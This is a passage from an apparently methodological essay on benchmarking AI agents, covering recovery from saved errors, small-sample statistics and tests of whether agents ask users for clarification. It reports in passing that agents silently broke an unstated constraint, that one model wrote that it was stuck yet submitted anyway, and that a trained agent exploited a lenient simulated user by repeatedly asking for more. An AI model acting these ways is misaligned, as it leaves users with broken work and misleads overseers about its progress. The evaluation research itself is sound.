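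The coding figure is also uncertain. It is 7.6% if the tests must pass after the correct patch is applied, but 52.4% if the patch only has to still apply to the changed code. The 7.6% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's report of finding a decisive step in 120 of the 198 runs under the stricter definition, since 7.6% of 198 is only 15.

Replaying the correct solution is still an easy way to begin sorting saved errors. If it works, the designer has shown that the error can be fixed; otherwise, the designer should mark the error as unknown and look for another way to fix it. Naagarajan and Streif also replayed complete runs to check whether the results matched the benchmark's own scores. The results matched in all 100 telecom runs they checked but only 80 of 100 airline runs, so they left out the airline results.

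An agent can technically fix nearly every error in a program like dpipe, because it can rewrite the code from scratch. Whether an error can be fixed matters more when the agent's actions affect things outside the codebase, for example when it has deleted the only copy of some data or emailed a customer.

### Other agents' mistakes and small samples

Starting every agent from the same error makes the comparison fair, but most of the agents have to continue work they didn't do. In Letta's test, models did worst when they received the full list of the failed agent's actions, somewhat better with a summary, and best with only the machine as that agent had left it. The record of the failed attempt seems to have misled the models more than it helped them.

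In one case that Graviet and Shah examined, an agent that resumed from a saved state used about 190,000 tokens, while a successful attempt from scratch needed about 90,000. The new agent had the old one's files but had to work out again how everything fitted together. A shared-error test may therefore underestimate how well agents repair their own work when they still remember doing it. It could also overestimate this if agents are quicker to doubt code they didn't write.

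Designers can check for this by collecting errors from every agent they test and comparing how well each agent handles its own errors and the others'. In SecondChance, the ten open-weight models that made the errors were also tested on them, so the released data would allow a rough first comparison, with about 13 checkpoints per model. None of the errors came from GPT-6.1-sol, and the set may lack the mistakes that strong models typically make.

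The samples are also too small for most other purposes. If the 75 checkpoints were independent, the 95% interval around GPT-6.1-sol's unaided 16% would run from about 9% to 26%. All 18 fixable τ²-bench errors come from 14 telecom tasks.

Running the same few tasks more times doesn't make up for having so few. UndoBench's main study has 5,760 runs but only 12 workflows, and results within a workflow were often identical. On five of the workflows, simple retries caused a duplicate action in all 400 runs. Sah and colleagues estimate that idempotency keys improved recovery by 10.7 points in that study, with an interval from 0 to 24.

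A designer would need nearly 400 independent errors to have an 80% chance of telling a 50% recovery rate from a 60% one, or somewhat fewer if both agents face the same errors. Fail-stop benchmarks should supply enough errors, since they produce a saved failure every time a trial ends early. EvoCode-Bench alone included 1,352 attempts, most of which failed. But those failures all come from 26 tasks, so they aren't fully independent, and a recovery benchmark would need many more tasks to separate agents of similar ability.

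## Testing whether an agent asks for clarification

An agent repairs an artefact after something has gone wrong with it. It asks for clarification earlier, when it notices that a request leaves something out and doesn't want to build on a guess. An agent can often work out a repair from the code and the request, but no amount of work on the code will reveal a fact that only the user knows. Clarification therefore needs someone who can answer, and the answer gives the agent information it didn't have. (Asking permission to fix an existing error belongs to recovery.)

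Suppose the user wants dpipe to reject any file in which more than 3% of the rows break the schema, but writes only "too many rows". The agent guesses 5%, implements that correctly, and fails a test that uses a file with 4% bad rows. Fail-stop scoring gives it zero, the same score as an agent that knew the figure but wrote a bug. If it had guessed 3%, it would have received the same credit as an agent that asked.

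Asking for clarification wouldn't help in a trial with fixed instructions, because nobody is there to answer. If an agent in EvoCode-Bench ended its turn with a question, Harbor would presumably test the unfinished program and stop the trial. The agent should rarely need to ask, because Shen and colleagues designed their tests to check only stated requirements. Even the terse follow-up requests make sense given the earlier conversation.

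*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) tests how agents perform when a request is incomplete and their questions get no reply. It uses one complete and six incomplete versions of each of 48 tool-using tasks, with 20,160 runs in total across five models and four tool layers. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with the complete request and 12.5% of runs with the goal missing. In some of the failed runs, the agent had stopped to ask for the goal, which was arguably the right thing to do.

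When the researchers omitted a constraint, such as a ban on reading certain files, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks but violated the constraint every time, so their success rate was zero. This result is weak evidence of poor judgement, because an agent has little reason to ask about a constraint when nothing suggests that it exists.

### Building the test

A designer could turn the dpipe example into a test of clarification like this:

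1. Choose a round that agents usually pass, and run it on its own from the reference state, so that a wrong guess can't cause more failures in later rounds.
2. Withhold one requirement that the tests check and the agent can't infer, but leave a sign that something is missing. "Too many rows" does this.
3. Check the gap by running several strong agents. Nearly all should fail without the missing detail and pass once they have it.
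4. Add a simulated user who knows the figure and gives it only in reply to a question about it.
5. Include fully specified versions as controls, with the same way to ask. Any question about a control is needless.

The designer should keep the instructions about asking for clarification identical throughout, because small differences in the setup can change how often agents ask. In AM-Bench, agents asked in 26.6% of incomplete runs under the NullClaw tool layer and in 8.5–10.7% under the other three.

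Removing a detail can also turn the request into a different but complete task. For example, if "all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "all users", an agent that returns all users has done what was asked. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) excludes such cases. It also found that vague phrases such as "the file" can be harder for agents than a deleted detail, because the agent often makes a confident assumption.

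### How much of the loss does asking recover?

The designer runs each task under three conditions:

| Condition | What the agent gets | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | The complete request | F |
| Withheld | The incomplete request and nobody to ask | W |
| Askable | The incomplete request and a user who can answer | A |

The missing requirement costs F − W, and asking wins back A − W, so

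share of the loss recovered = (A − W) / (F − W)

Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks with full information, 10 with a requirement withheld, and 52 when it can ask about the withheld requirement. Asking recovers 42 of the 70 lost tasks, or 60%. With only 100 tasks, the 95% interval for that percentage is roughly 44% to 76%.

The logs can show why the agent didn't recover more. Suppose it asked about the missing requirement in 65 tasks and passed 48 of them, or 74%, which is close to its 80% pass rate with full information. It passed only 4 of the 35 tasks where it didn't ask. This agent uses the answers well, so its main problem is that it doesn't ask often enough.

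The controls matter when comparing it with a second agent that asks about nearly everything:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with full information | 80% | 80% |
| Passes with the requirement withheld | 10% | 10% |
| Passes when it can ask | 52% | 74% |
| Share of the loss recovered | 60% | 91% |
| Asks when something is missing | 65% | 95% |
| Asks when nothing is missing | 20% | 90% |

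Agent B's advantage looks much smaller once we consider how often real requests have gaps. If one in ten does, then over 1,000 requests Agent A interrupts the user 245 times and rescues 42 tasks, while Agent B interrupts 905 times and rescues 64. Agent B therefore rescues 22 more tasks, with 30 extra interruptions for each one. That might be worth it for a payment system but probably not for a personal website.

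A designer who has no simulated user can still roughly estimate how much asking would help. Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run in which the agent asked something with the same system's average on the complete request. When the goal was missing, success rose from 12.5% to 36.6%, which recovered 38% of the loss. When a constraint was missing, it rose only from zero to 3.2%, because agents rarely asked. These estimates are probably too high, since they assume that one question recovers all the missing information.

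### Asking when nothing is missing

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified under three conditions: with the full problem report, with a shortened report, and with a shortened report and a user they could question. One language model shortened the reports, and another played the user, who had the full version. All the models tested did significantly better with the shortened report when they could ask questions, but still significantly worse than with the full report.

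The instructions required agents to ask questions, so this comparison measures how well they use the answers. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, so it could tell the agent more than the full report did. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-information score. This ratio, A/F, is different from the share of the loss recovered. In the example above, an agent that never asked would recover none of the loss but still reach 10/80, or 12.5%, of its full score.

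In a separate experiment, the agents could choose whether to ask, and each received either the full or the shortened report. The researchers tried three prompts that encouraged questions to different degrees:

| Model and encouragement | Asked about a full report | Didn't ask about a shortened one | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, neutral | 8% | 44% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 3% | 18% | 89% |
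| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate | 24% | 9% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, moderate | 95% | 9% | 47% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, any prompt | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.1 missed equally few of the shortened reports, but only the controls show that Llama asked about almost everything. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask, likewise finds that methods that ask about equally often can differ a lot in how often they correctly decide whether to ask.

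### Two studies where asking was optional

Pu and colleagues removed information from tasks in three existing benchmarks and let agents decide whether to ask. The results on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, are the easiest to interpret because each incomplete task has one complete original. The last column is calculated from the published scores, which count a task as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

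| Model | Full information | Withheld | Askable | Runs with a question | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 43% |

Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 score 100% because the researchers kept only tasks that these two and one other model had passed. Both would probably score somewhat lower in a fresh run on the complete tasks. That would raise their share recovered, so Sonnet 4.5's lead in the last column means little.

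Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, with 150 software tasks and 150 database queries. Each task has three to five *blockers*, which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory details that the agent must resolve to pass. They kept a task only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without help, and at least one passed it close to 90% of the time when given every detail.

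| Model | Queries: full information | Queries: askable | Blockers resolved | Software: full information | Software: askable | Blockers resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |

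Opus 4.6 recovered 40–43% of the loss on queries and 7–14% on software, if its pass rate without help was between 0 and 5%. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agents can do the work but judge badly when to ask. The low recall supports this, but the pass rates exaggerate the problem in the same way that fail-stop scores do. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers resolves all four in 14% of single attempts. Given three attempts, it succeeds at least once 36% of the time, which is close to Opus 4.6's actual 39.3%. Withholding one requirement at a time gives a pass rate that is easier to interpret.

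An agent that notices a gap doesn't always ask about it either. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work anyway.

Better models than these now exist. The scores illustrate how to use the method, and newer agents may well ask for clarification more sensibly.

### When the answer arrives

An agent can also ask the right question too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) removed the option of asking and supplied the missing detail at set points in the run. This measures how much an answer helps at each point, whether or not the agent would have asked for it.

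On the MCP-Atlas tasks with an unclear goal, agents passed 80% with full information and 40% without it. They passed 78% when they received the missing information a tenth of the way through the run, 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths. Details about which data to use stayed useful longer, until about halfway through. The samples are small, with 5 to 28 combinations of task and model for each kind of detail.

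In the paper's software tasks with a missing constraint, agents had a pass rate of 56% without the answer and 68% when it came nine tenths of the way through. This contradicts the abstract's stronger claim that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none.

In a separate set of 300 sessions where agents could ask for clarification, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came about halfway through, too late to help much with an unclear goal. A designer should therefore record whether the agent asks and when each question comes.

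Letting agents ask only at the start would be simpler, but they would miss many of the gaps in a task. When Trinh and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a query task without access to the database, the share of blockers it resolved fell from 61% to 11%, because it had to look at the data to see what was missing.

### Simulated users who say too much

A test can't show whether an agent would ask for missing information if the simulated user volunteers it. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated customers with real people and found that most general-purpose models playing the customer inflated the agents' success rates. Agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers, who tended to give all the relevant details at the start.

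Some simulated users withhold details until the agent asks a question, but then answer almost any question. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an agent learned during training to keep asking whether the user had anything to add, because the simulated user replied each time with the next hidden detail. The researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training.

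In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), the simulated user releases a detail only when a question matches it, and deflects other questions without hinting at what is hidden. If one question matches several details, the user releases them all. In HiL-Bench, a language model only decides whether a question matches a blocker, and the agent then gets either a stored answer or the words "irrelevant question". *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses a fixed script for its longer conversations. Stored answers and scripts are easier to reproduce than free conversation, but they may reject a good question with unusual wording.

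The designer should test the simulated user before testing any agents. *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark for legal advice, does this with prepared questions on 72 cases. For dpipe, the designer could ask:

- "What share of bad rows is too many?" and "When should dpipe give up on a file?" Both should get the answer 3%.
- "Is there anything else about bad rows?" This is too vague to earn the figure.
- The first question again, after removing the figure from the user's notes. The user should say that they don't know, and shouldn't invent a number.

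A realistic simulated user may still be unsuitable for this test. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built the simulated user in *SWE-Together* from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. After each of the agent's turns, the simulated user either stays silent or sends a message based on what the original user wanted. Human judges who compared its conversations with real ones picked the simulated one as real 46% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

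But this user also corrects the agent without being asked. The benchmark counts the corrections each agent needs, which range from 1.38 per trial for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.17 for MiniMax-2.7. An agent that guesses wrong and gets corrected can still finish the task, so the count doesn't show whether the agent should have asked first. Wu and colleagues also say that the benchmark covers few ambiguous tasks. To test clarification, a designer would have to stop this user from revealing the withheld requirement until the agent asks.

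Recorded sessions are still useful for varying the user's behaviour. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses them to derive three personas for 341 tasks in which a model turns a vague idea into a requirements document. Conversations with expert users were short and efficient, while those with vague users were longer and revealed little. The models' performance varied substantially between personas, so a result with one perfectly informed user may not hold for others.

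### Gaps that the code already fills

A request can look incomplete even though the repository contains the answer. If dpipe's configuration file sets the limit at 3%, a good agent will find it there without asking the user. If the test's designer has overlooked that setting, the test will penalise the agent for not asking.

Pu and colleagues found such cases by running agents on the incomplete tasks. They call a gap *benign* if agents reliably fill it in themselves, and they deliberately kept some benign gaps. On their software tasks, where 35 of the 100 incomplete versions were benign, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 79% without the missing information and did no better when it could ask.

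Benign gaps are good additional controls because they show whether an agent looks for missing information before asking. Twenty of the 100 incomplete MCP-Atlas tasks were benign, and GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of all runs, so it must have asked in at least 85% of the runs on benign tasks. Designers should report these tasks separately because asking can do little to improve results on them.

An agent may also remember the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Qwen 3 Coder filled gaps in the shortened reports from what it already knew, which may have raised the score it got without help. A requirement the designer invents, such as the 3% limit, is safer than one from a public project's history. The designer should also repeat the check with each new generation of models, because a stronger agent may find clues that earlier ones missed.

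### Limiting the number of questions

*Asking What Matters* (2026) finds that results on software tasks often level off or get worse as agents ask more questions, partly because the answers add irrelevant material. The model trained in that study matched GPT-5's success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

Trinh and colleagues discourage excessive questions with a score called Ask-F1. Like the SWE-Milestone score, it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but here precision is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real blocker, and recall is the share of blockers the agent resolves.

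An agent that resolves 80% of the blockers by asking 50 questions, with a precision of 8%, gets an Ask-F1 of only 14.5%. But every task scored with Ask-F1 has something to ask about, so the metric can't measure how often an agent would interrupt a user whose request was complete. Measuring that still requires the fully specified controls.

An agent asks fewer questions when told that the user is busy, but it also benefits less from being able to ask. Pu and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 over 300 runs. When the prompt described a user waiting to help, the agent asked 266 questions, and being able to ask raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points. When the prompt described a busy executive who shouldn't be disturbed over minor details, the agent asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points.

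A designer can also set a hard limit on questions. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a fixed number of queries about a factory's processes but doesn't limit requests for data. It tests whether agents stop an analysis when a check fails, so it doesn't show how a limit affects asking, but the same rule would work for dpipe. An agent could read the code as much as it liked, and each fact it requested from the user would count toward the limit. If the limit applied to messages instead, an agent could put ten questions in one message, and compound questions were already the most common flaw that Pu and colleagues found.
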